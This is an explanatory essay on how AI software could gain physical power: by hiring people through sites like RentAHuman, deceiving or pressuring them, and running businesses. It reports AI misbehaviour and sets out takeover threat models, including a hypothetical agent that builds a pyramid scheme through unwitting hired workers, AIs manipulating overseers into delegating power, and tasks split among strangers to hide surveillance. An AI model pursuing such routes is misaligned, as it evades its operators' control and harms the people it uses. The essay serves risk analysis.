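# How AI software could gain physical power: hired people, hacked infrastructure, robots and factories

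## What it means for software to gain physical power

An AI system is software, usually running in a data centre. It can send messages, write code, spend from an account it has access to and operate machines that accept commands over a network, but it has no body, so it can't itself lift a box or block someone who wants to cut the power to its building. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe assume that these abilities would give it power over the physical world, including over people who resist. Whether an AI would ever try to gain that power is a separate question.

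AI software that acts in the physical world is usually compared to a person who works remotely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and has every interface available to a human working virtually. It would have no body, but it could use a computer to order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions, and control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment.

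A remote worker can get a lot done this way, but only with a bank that keeps the account open, a courier with a van, courts that enforce the contract and an employer who doesn't object. An AI acting with its operators' approval can rely on the same support. An AI acting against its operators needs that support to continue after the operators find out, or needs to replace it. Either is much harder than getting access to a keyboard.

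The premise at issue is that an AI able to transform the economy could also overpower whoever opposed it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) presents a version of this premise as the last of three steps in the standard argument for existential risk, after the claims that advanced systems will have goals and that those goals will be bad. It gives two ways the premise could come true. Superhuman systems might destroy humanity quickly because they are exceptionally good at designing technology or at strategy, or they might gradually gain control of the future because power and resources flow to the more intelligent party. Both depend on a physical step that is easy to overlook, since somebody or something has to build the technology in the first case and hold on to the resources in the second.

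Economic importance alone doesn't give software physical power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Electricity transformed the economy without overpowering anyone. People who think AI could overpower humans would answer that electricity doesn't plan. That difference is why the question is worth asking, but a plan has no physical effect until a person or a machine acts on it.

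### Two versions of the general argument

Holden Karnofsky argues from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would attack anyone and asks only whether they would win. His main version also assumes that they are no cleverer than people. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power that went into training would then buy

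$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds of work},$$

or roughly 300 million years. So the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply.

Karnofsky compares a large population of AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry in that case, and so should worry about the AIs too.

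The headcount is a ratio of two guesses. If each mind took ten times the resources to run, the number would fall to about 30 million. That wouldn't weaken the argument much, since 30 million skilled and coordinated opponents are still a lot. (Amodei's own version of the thought experiment has 50 million.) But the headcount doesn't measure what these minds could do at a distance, which is what the comparison is about.

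AIs also differ from the people on the other planet in two ways, one a disadvantage for AIs and the other an advantage. First, AIs run on servers in particular buildings under particular governments, so humans could switch them off, which they could not do to another planet. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for AIs, but answers that they could obtain property safe from shutdown, an "AI headquarters". Second, AIs would not start as strangers, as the people on the other planet do. Karnofsky expects them to be embedded throughout the economy from the start, possibly already operating large numbers of robots and weapons, because their owners profit from putting them there.

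Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list ways a digital AI could act in the physical world in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could get help from people by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking them. It could also use robots, by hacking them or persuading someone to hand them over. Yudkowsky and Soares point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and to two early cases in which language models brought groups of people together in person. In one, the models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

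Amodei gives much the same answer to what he calls the best counterargument, that AI lacks a body. He adds that people already do many things on behalf of someone they have never met. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that control in general doesn't require intervening physically, as an engineer can in a power plant, and that governments and teachers can be very much in control without it.

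The controllers in these real examples had help that is easy to overlook. A crime boss in prison usually built his organisation before his arrest, and its members know what happens to people who cross him. People answer a government's letters partly because the police can enforce them. An AI starting from nothing would have to build an organisation and give people a reason to obey, using the same channels whose effectiveness the examples are meant to show.

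### Why people ask for mechanisms

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, posted a *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* on the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI quoted one existing story, Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that orders proteins from mail-order laboratories, and asked for other ways an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources or manufacturing ability, using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. MIRI argued that concrete routes would help people prepare and would probably motivate them more than abstract arguments do.

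Some readers objected to the second reason. One called the post a request for scary stories and said that an actual analysis would begin with pages of assumptions about the available technology, the AI's energy and computing needs, and its motives. Another jokingly proposed a story set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The joke shows that the AI in a story contributes very little if the storyteller may assume any technology.

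The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that it is reasonable to worry about AI gaining power without knowing exactly how it would happen. It lists seven techniques an AI might use, from hacking to developing weapons, but notes that people in 1945 would have been right to worry about nuclear weapons even though nobody could have predicted how the danger would develop. Any one story is also less likely than the overall risk. One reader replied that this had always been the least convincing part of the case for AI risk. The reader argued that no plan on that scale has ever worked perfectly, and that an AI would make mistakes because it couldn't rehearse subjugating humanity.

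Having many routes to physical power helps an AI more if the routes fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten routes each have a 5 percent chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40 percent. If all ten fail at the same point, say because the authorities cut the power once they notice, the chance stays at 5 percent no matter how many routes there are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the general rule that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway, and that each step needs its own argument.

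### From a single effect to lasting control

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "power" for quite different achievements. Four working terms help to distinguish them when comparing routes. These terms don't come from any of the sources above.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical effect | A single change that software causes in the physical world | Hundreds of people stand in a street waiting for a parade |
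| Directed labour | People or machines that carry out a continuing series of tasks on a system's instructions | Drivers take one job after another from a dispatch app |
| Productive capacity | The ability to make, maintain and replace machines, energy supply and computers | An industrial complex rebuilds its own robots, generators and servers |
| Durable control | Keeping the use of people, machines or territory while others try to take it away | A small state holds its borders because stronger neighbours hesitate to attack |

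The parade is good evidence that text can get a crowd to gather, but not that the same people would have come back the next morning to work a shift. The dispatch app does get people to work shift after shift, but the company that owns it can turn it off at any time. Even if an industrial complex could rebuild everything on its site, anyone able to send in soldiers could seize it. A large collection of examples of physical effects would therefore show almost nothing about durable control, because in nearly all of them nobody was trying to stop the software.

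The terms don't have to apply in order, though. An AI with powerful human allies might hold territory without having any factories, and Karnofsky mentions a deal with a government as one way to get protection. The AI would then depend on its allies to replace worn-out computers, and the allies could change their minds.

Destruction is the hardest case to classify. One commenter on the LessWrong request brought up Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The commenter wrote that causing such damage is far from taking useful control, since nobody could have used Stuxnet to run the Iranian nuclear programme remotely and build bombs with it. Another commenter answered with a line from the novel *Dune*, that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. Both have a point. The power to destroy can become durable control through threats, but only if the threatened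 party believes the threat and can't find and disarm whoever is making it. Stuxnet is relevant to the first condition at most.

Durable control on a world scale is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI could fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage and still do terrible harm, for example through an attack that wrecked civilisation along with the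 AI's own servers.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes his team's search for any scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team judged that human extinction would be immensely hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause. The AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing. It would also need to be able to keep operating after there were no people left to support it.

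The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That is a fair answer about extinction, but it assumes that the AI gains control and never loses it, and that assumption most needs an argument.

### Power that owners hand over

An AI could take robots, money or authority, or their owners could hand them over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes scenarios in which a system undermines control, for instance by disabling oversight, from "passive" ones, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two reasons to expect AI to take over key decisions. People have an incentive to empower AI because it cuts costs and wins market share, and AI built by current methods might attempt a takeover. *Gradual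 Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the handover alone could leave citizens struggling to keep basic autonomy in their own countries, once AI systems produce most economic value and do most of the work of government.

Claims about power an AI is given and power it takes require different evidence. If a firm lets an AI run its warehouse, we can see what the AI does with the authority it was given, but not whether it could have taken the warehouse against the firm's will. Similarly, proof that no AI could steal a fleet of robots wouldn't rule out the owner handing the fleet over. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies might do this and be proud of their boldness.

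Some cases mix the two kinds of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects power-seeking systems to manipulate their overseers into delegating more. Sienicki and Sienicki judge delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice, whatever rights they keep on paper. If the owner can take the authority back, the AI was directing labour only temporarily, but if the owner tries and fails, the AI had durable control, largely regardless of how the arrangement began.

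### Questions for every route

Hired people, hacked pumps and robot factories have little in common on the surface. The same six questions apply to all of them.

1. What access and money does the route start from? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people must first deploy a system where it has, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. A story that opens with a full bank account and administrator passwords has skipped a step.
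2. Who or what acts? It may be a person who knows the requester is an AI, a person who doesn't, or a machine, and each can refuse or break down in its own way.
3. How does the system check the result? Software gets an error message when code fails. It may get nothing at all when a contractor pours bad concrete, or it may get a photograph of somebody else's good concrete.
4. How does the route scale? Copying software is cheap, but Amodei, who imagines AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, allows that the response time of the physical world may limit it. A hundred errands may also need a hundred willing strangers.
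5. Who notices? Banks, neighbours, suppliers and the police all see parts of a physical project, and a larger project gives them more to see.
6. What can opponents do once they know? The reader who objected to 80,000 Hours' scenarios pointed out that an AI needs electricity to live and people don't, and that nearly all military equipment still has some manual components. The same reader added that this may change. Karnofsky raises a further difficulty for the defenders, which is that the AI systems they turn to for help might be coordinating with the other side.

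## Paying people, from single errands to running a business

Hiring someone is the most ordinary way for software to get something done in the physical world. It doesn't require breaking into anything or, if the job is innocent, lying to anyone. The person hired can see and handle things, and may also have a driving licence and know the neighbourhood.

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through other software with little supervision) hire people. Semafor linked the site to the old warning about AIs that pay people to act for them. The jobs it cited from Wired's reporting were less alarming, and included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and delivering CBD gummies for $75 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

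### One errand from start to finish

Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how a job on RentAHuman works. A developer connects an agent to the site through an API (a set of commands that other programs can call) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or posts a "bounty", a public job that people apply for. The site takes the pay in advance and holds it in escrow until the job is done. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a time-stamped or geotagged photo. If the agent accepts the proof, the site pays the worker.

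An agent needs money to pay people, but it has no legal identity, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* points out, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) assumes the usual arrangement, in which a user gives the agent a credit card or the login to an account. The user can cancel the card, so an AI acting against its user would need other funds. It might use cryptocurrency, because anyone can create a wallet without showing a passport, or act through a company. The JURIST article describes a 1986 argument by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen that a company could replace its workers with machines, hand its decisions to computers, buy back its own shares and carry on with nobody in it, and that nothing in corporate law would prevent this. But somebody still has to register the company, and its bank will normally ask who owns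 it.

RentAHuman started with cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers peg to an ordinary currency. But workers needed a wallet to receive them, and The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* cited reports that few had connected one. By March the site was also paying through the card processor Stripe, according to Becher, and JURIST's commentator later found ordinary card and bank-transfer payments. These options make it easier to pay a stranger, but the requester's money then passes through companies that must check their customers' identities and can freeze an account while they investigate. Stablecoins only partly avoid this problem, since the largest issuers can freeze tokens held at a particular address. Freezing an account stops every errand that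 depends on it, so an AI with many workers would benefit from many accounts, most of which would need a real person's identity.

Checks on workers also shrink the labour pool. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer licensed in Iran, learned while registering that bounties weren't available there. A site that lists profiles in a hundred countries may not be able to pay people in all of them.

Finding applicants is easy, but getting the job done can be harder. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reported that a $40 job to collect a parcel from a San Francisco post office drew 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. This may be because post offices often require identification or written authorisation before they hand over certain parcels, a problem that more applicants wouldn't solve. The agent also has to choose among strangers it can't meet, write instructions that cover problems such as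 a locked door or a shop that has moved, and answer questions while the worker is still there.

The agent then has to find out what happened. A photo shows nearly all of a job like holding a sign, but very little of a repair behind a wall. The agent could pay a second person to inspect the work, but that would take more money and involve another stranger who might ask questions. Payment can go wrong even when the work is good. Becher reports that in March the site's founders were still sorting out payment errors by hand.

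### What the postings asked for

The most detailed evidence about the site comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. Each posting carried an identifier showing how it had reached the site. People or programs had posted 204 through the web page. Another 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP, both meant for programs, which together accounted for 99 postings, about a third of the total. The median price was $25 per worker.

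Mehta and Deshkumar separately read every posting and marked whether it was relevant to security. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.86. They settled disagreements by discussion and sorted the suspicious postings into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Open email and phone-service accounts for $12 to $15; open verified financial accounts for $150 |
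| Identity proxy | 4 | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as somebody else for $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Take GPS-tagged photos of a glacier; ring a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account, with up to 500 people at $1 each |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | Assist with a login code for $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Register with a cryptocurrency exchange and pass its identity check for $3 to $5 |

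Some postings in the table are much worse than others. Impersonating someone at a job interview is clearly fraud, but seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings asked someone to ring an organisation and report back. The coders also marked as security-relevant a delivery in Barcelona, for which the advertisement, reprinted by Krook, requested a cold Pepsi for theוagent's own user, David. Mehta and Deshkumar present this delivery as a complete path from software to the physical world, since the agent, called Clawdia, had specified the item, the recipient, the place and the exact time. The same mechanism would also serve a worse purpose, but that is true of a telephone too. A posting that asked somebody to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person is closer to what people fear.

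The account and referral postings matter most for the obstacles above. An identity check is meant to prevent an AI from opening an account on its own, but here people were offering $150 for an account that a human had already opened and verified. The buyer could still lose the account, because the seller can report it or try to take it back, and the bank can freeze it when its use stops matching its owner. An AI would also need some money before it could buy its first account. Still, identity checks may not keep an AI out of the financial system if people are willing to pass them on its behalf.

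Although the marketplace was built to give AI a physical presence, most of its postings were for chores that people could do from home. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 on-site jobs and report them as 8.3 percent of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 percent, and 8.3 percent would be about 25 jobs.

Requesters had also filled very few places. One posting can offer hundreds of places, and the 303 postings offered 12,049 in total, of which requesters had filled 295, or 2.4 percent. The paper's breakdown by channel gives 0.8 percent instead. Another passage counts the 295 places as 295 postings and so claims that 97 percent of postings were at least partly filled, which can't be right because more than half were still open. The number of applications is also uncertain, because the text gives 50,953 but the totals for the three channels add up to 29,953. By either count, the site had plenty of willing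 people.

On the day of the download, the site's homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of places in those 303 postings. The "more than 11,000 job ads" that Semafor reported in February and the 11,300 active bounties in Becher's article were therefore probably places too, not separate postings. Becher compared the 11,300 with 590,000 registered workers and got a ratio of roughly 50 to one. In February there were nearly 1,800 registered workers for each posting.

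Some requesters took the work without paying. To see how the site treated workers, one of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, which Mehta and Deshkumar read as a sign that unpaid work was common. Some requesters may instead have closed postings they no longer wanted. An AI with no money could get free labour this way only for acts so small that people do them while applying, and those people would probably not come back.

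Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening could catch the abuse. They wrote seven rules that flag features such as requests to create accounts, contact through outside messaging apps, or large numbers of places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, 51 of which the coders had marked as abuse. The test favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 postings. The classes in the table add up to only 35 postings, so the paper leaves at least 16 of the 51 unclassified. The results suggest that the site could have removed its crudest frauds with little effort, and that it apparently wasn't trying. The rules would be much less useful against an AI whose errands each look innocent.

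Abuse of this kind is also older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site whose clients were people, involved creating fake accounts, solving human-verification puzzles or similar work.

### Who was really posting

Software sent the 99 programmatic postings, but an AI did not necessarily decide to post them. Anyone with an API key can write a short script that posts twenty jobs in a minute, and an agent connected through MCP may have a person approving every step. The count could also miss some AIs, since an AI operating a web browser would count as a web user. The site's own label doesn't separate AIs from people, because it described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 programmatic ones.

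Mehta and Deshkumar found several other traces of automation. The busiest MCP account made 20 postings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". About 42 percent of consecutive programmatic postings came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 percent of those made on the web. Many titles were nearly identical, and some postings asked workers to send their results to addresses that fed directly into software. This is good evidence of automation, but a fixed script with no AI in it would leave the same traces.

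One of those traces also suggests that the automation didn't work very well. Some postings gave a return address beginning 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses for itself. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that a program on the poster's machine was waiting for the answers. Software may well have written the postings, but it couldn't have received replies that way, because a worker who followed the link would have sent the answer to their own computer.

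Becher recounts that the Wired journalist Reece Rogers offered his services on the site, heard almost nothing even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour, and found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own start-ups. Eight months after the launch, the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, similarly told iProfesional that people who manage or use agents usually post the jobs (*La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, 2026).

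The same article describes a person who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying, in Hungarian and English, that an AI had hired them for the job. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, had posted the job. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the posting gave no reason. Whether a person or an AI posted it, the Porto job is better evidence for this route than most of the study, because a stranger did a physical task for little money without being told its purpose.

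By late 2026 the site had grown mainly in the number of people offering to work. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles. The company had already reported 539,000 registered workers, over two thirds of that total, within two weeks of the launch. The homepage gives no number of completed jobs, but in March co-founder Patricia Tani put it at more than 5,500, according to Becher. The company now also markets itself to human customers who want a sign on a busy corner, a product tested or a storefront inspected. Letting an AI agent choose the worker is optional.

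The small amount of trade on RentAHuman is weak evidence that an AI couldn't hire people, because an AI that could pass for an ordinary customer would have no reason to use a site advertised for AIs. Krook expects agents to hire through established freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, and couriers and electricians do most of the jobs their customers order. It is harder to say whether an AI could coordinate enough of these orders to complete a larger project.

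### Why ten errands are harder than one

Suppose that each attempt at an errand costs $25 in pay, the median in the study, and another $10 to check. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. (The last two numbers are invented.) If the requester has to pay for failures as well, a finished errand takes two attempts on average and costs

$$\frac{25 + 10}{0.5} = 70 \text{ dollars.}$$

If escrow lets the requester withhold pay for failures, the cost falls to 25 + 10/0.5, or $45. An AI that could earn any money could easily afford either amount.

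A project made of errands that depend on one another is much more likely to fail. If ten errands must all succeed, and each gets one try with a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. With up to three tries each, an errand succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the chance that all ten succeed is 26 percent. Better workers or better instructions would raise these chances sharply.

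| Chance that one try succeeds | All ten succeed, one try each | All ten succeed, up to three tries each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% |

The right-hand column assumes that the requester notices every failure. If the check in the 50 percent case wrongly passes one botched job in five, each try has a 50 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of a failure that nobody notices and a 40 percent chance of leading to another try. Over three tries the chance of real success is 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16) = 0.78, and the chance of ten successful jobs in a row drops from 26 percent to 8 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the $10 check, which is the step where software far from the site has the least information.

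Retries take time as well. If each attempt takes a day and succeeds half the time, a requester who repeats each of the ten errands until it succeeds will need 20 days on average. Hiring three people at once for every step would be faster, but the requester would have to pay more people, and more of them would see part of the project.

Human project managers face the same arithmetic and still get houses built. They keep the contractors who did good work and change the plan when a step fails. An AI that did the same would move down the table, and the calculation's assumption that every try is independent would no longer hold. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the literature up to the end of August 2026, found better evidence that AI systems have gained new ways to act than that they reliably finish what they start, recover from errors or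 let anyone verify the result independently. It mentions a test of customer-service tasks on which a system that sometimes succeeded could look much less reliable when it had to succeed in every repeated trial.

### AI managers with a shop to run

Running a business is a better test of an AI system than an errand, because the system's earlier mistakes affect its later results. The best-known attempt, Project Vend, began in spring 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a version of Claude run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and for a while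 told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had given the shop newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and another AI as "chief executive", and had added machines in New York and London. The business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to basic procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, but employees could still talk it into bad deals. The improvement is real, though both the customers and the landlord supported the experiment.

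Andon Labs then moved on to full shops and cafés. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive of each business, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customers and logistics. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, read the CVs, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

The company's shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna the company credit card and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Good Morning America reported that Luna invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, sometimes after about three minutes, while rejecting others with very good CVs. Luna also chose what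 to sell and at what price, and it overstocked candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

New human managers make these mistakes too. Andon Market goes further than RentAHuman because people take instructions from an AI as a job, which is directed labour in the sense used earlier rather than a single physical effect. But a human company signed the lease, provided the card and, as Fortune notes, built in protections for the workers. Its founders didn't expect the business to be lucrative, so the shop can survive errors that would close an ordinary one. Andon Labs can also close it at any time. An AI trying to run a shop against its owner's wishes would need another person or company to sign for it, and would have to earn enough to pay the rent.

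RentAHuman says it has tried something similar. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's live deployments. The profile says such projects teach the company how agents spend money, coordinate people and recover from operational failures, but doesn't say how long the laundromat has run, how much it has taken in or how many errors were made. This is a three-person company's claim about its own product, and it shows at most that someone has tried having an AI manage a laundromat.

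Public events need more management than an errand but less than a business. The storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares cite came from the AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives several AI models their own computers and a shared goal. In 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The models planned the event for several weeks, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. Viewers had given the models advice in a public chat, and a human volunteer hosted the evening. The models got people to come without paying them, but part of the attraction was that an AI had organised the event. That attraction will probably fade as such invitations become common, and an AI that had to hide that it was an AI couldn't use it.

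### Who is liable when the worker doesn't know

Hired people are also a risk to whoever hires them, because they can refuse, talk or go to the police. Splitting a project into harmless pieces reduces that risk. In an example from JURIST, a person who wants to learn someone's daily movements has an agent divide the job among several strangers, each of whom sees only one ordinary fact. These strangers would be unwitting proxies, people acting for a requester or purpose they don't know.

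Krook asks who would be guilty of the resulting crime, mostly under English law. English courts have long called a person who commits a criminal act without knowing it an "innocent agent", and they hold whoever arranged the act guilty instead. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, though he hadn't given the child the apple himself, and didn't convict the wife.

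With an AI in the husband's place, there may be nobody above the worker to convict. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and discovers weeks later that it has set up a pyramid scheme and hired people on Fiverr to register the company and organise the meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer didn't foresee one. The AI can't be guilty because the law doesn't treat it as a person with a mind. The workers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of, or perhaps if they deliberately avoided finding out. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap.

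Krook measures the gap by asking whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would each be liable in five scenarios, which range from a misbehaving agent to a chain of agents that hire one another. The party is clearly liable in one of the 20 outcomes, where a user orders the crime. In ten, liability depends on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence. In the other nine, the party is not liable.

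The count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes involve the AI itself, which can't be liable in any scenario. Without the AI, a person or company avoids liability in four of 15 outcomes. The outcomes also aren't equally common. If most crimes of this sort begin with a criminal user, as seems likely for now, the law is already clearest about the most common case.

The gap may be wider than Krook suggests in one respect, though. Krook relies on an older rule under which a user could be convicted of a more serious crime than the one they asked their agent to commit, if they foresaw that the agent might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so the user would be harder to convict.

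Krook proposes closing the gap by making users and workers strictly liable (liable without proof of intent or negligence) for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to society as a whole. Krook also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for workers who are given jobs by an AI, which could mean asking questions before accepting a very large money transfer.

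Part of the case for all this is deterrence, and here Krook offers argument and no measurements. The RentAHuman study contains a little evidence, and it isn't encouraging. The request for help with one-time passcodes attracted 79 applications, and a posting from the poster who wanted an interview impersonator attracted 72. One advertisement for new email and phone-service accounts drew 87 applications from 841 views, or about 10 percent. Across the whole site the rate was 5 percent, or 9 percent on the paper's higher count of applications. An openly dubious job therefore did at least as well as an average one. Applying costs nothing, of course, and some applicants may have lived where they had little to fear from an American prosecutor. People who were put off left no trace, either. But if the threat of prosecution was discouraging many people, this is a place where one would expect to see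 it. (Foreign intelligence services also find people online who will commit sabotage for modest pay, despite long prison sentences.)

The threat of punishment can't deter people who don't know they're taking part in a crime. Strict liability is meant to give them a reason to find out. That may help with a suspicious money transfer, but it wouldn't help with someone asked to note which car was parked outside a house, because they would have no way to discover the crime. Punishing them would also mostly be unfair. Punishing the AI is no better. Krook rejects the idea partly because a user could open a new chat. A fine would also do little to deter an AI that is already working against its operators.

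Platforms and payment companies are easier to deter because they have assets and a known address. They can also see many errands at once. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to limit how fast one account can post, require a human to approve risky jobs and tell workers whether a program posted the job. If platforms were held responsible for crimes they helped to arrange, they would have a reason to take these steps and to notice when several of their workers were watching the same person. An AI could still spread its errands across several platforms, and then no single company would see them all.

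## Persuading, deceiving and threatening people

People also do things for free, or for reasons that turn out to be false. An AI would have to rely on this if it had no money, or if it needed someone to do a task that nobody would knowingly accept.

An AI could get people to help it in four ways, each requiring different knowledge and wearing off at a different speed. Persuasion gives someone reasons to want what the AI wants. Deception hides who is asking or what the task is for. Emotional attachment makes someone want to please or protect the AI. A threat makes refusing worse for someone than helping.

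| Method | What the AI has to know | How long the influence has to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | What the person believes now, and which arguments might move them | Until the act is done, or through every later doubt if the work continues |
| Deception | What an ordinary request looks like, and what the person is likely to check | Until the act is done and nobody can undo it |
| Emotional attachment | The person's history, moods and needs, which usually take many conversations to learn | Months or years, including any changes to the AI itself |
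| Threats | A secret or weakness, and what the person fears more than giving in | As long as the AI needs obedience, and then as long as the victim could report it |

Real cases often mix them. Romance fraud, for example, uses deception to create attachment and sometimes ends in threats.

### How far a conversation can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people who persuade professionally or competitively in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, paid survey participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

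Compared with the control group, professional canvassers shifted people's views by 6.9 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI.

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and they still trailed the AI by about four points.

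Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing when a partner made things up.

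To get something done in the physical world, an AI needs people to act, not just agree. The fourth experiment came closer to testing whether an AI can make that happen. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, tried to get participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

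The ratio is impressive, but participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost £2 and produced 21 pence. A stranger who isn't being paid can just close the window. Giving away part of a windfall is also much easier than doing something tiring or illegal.

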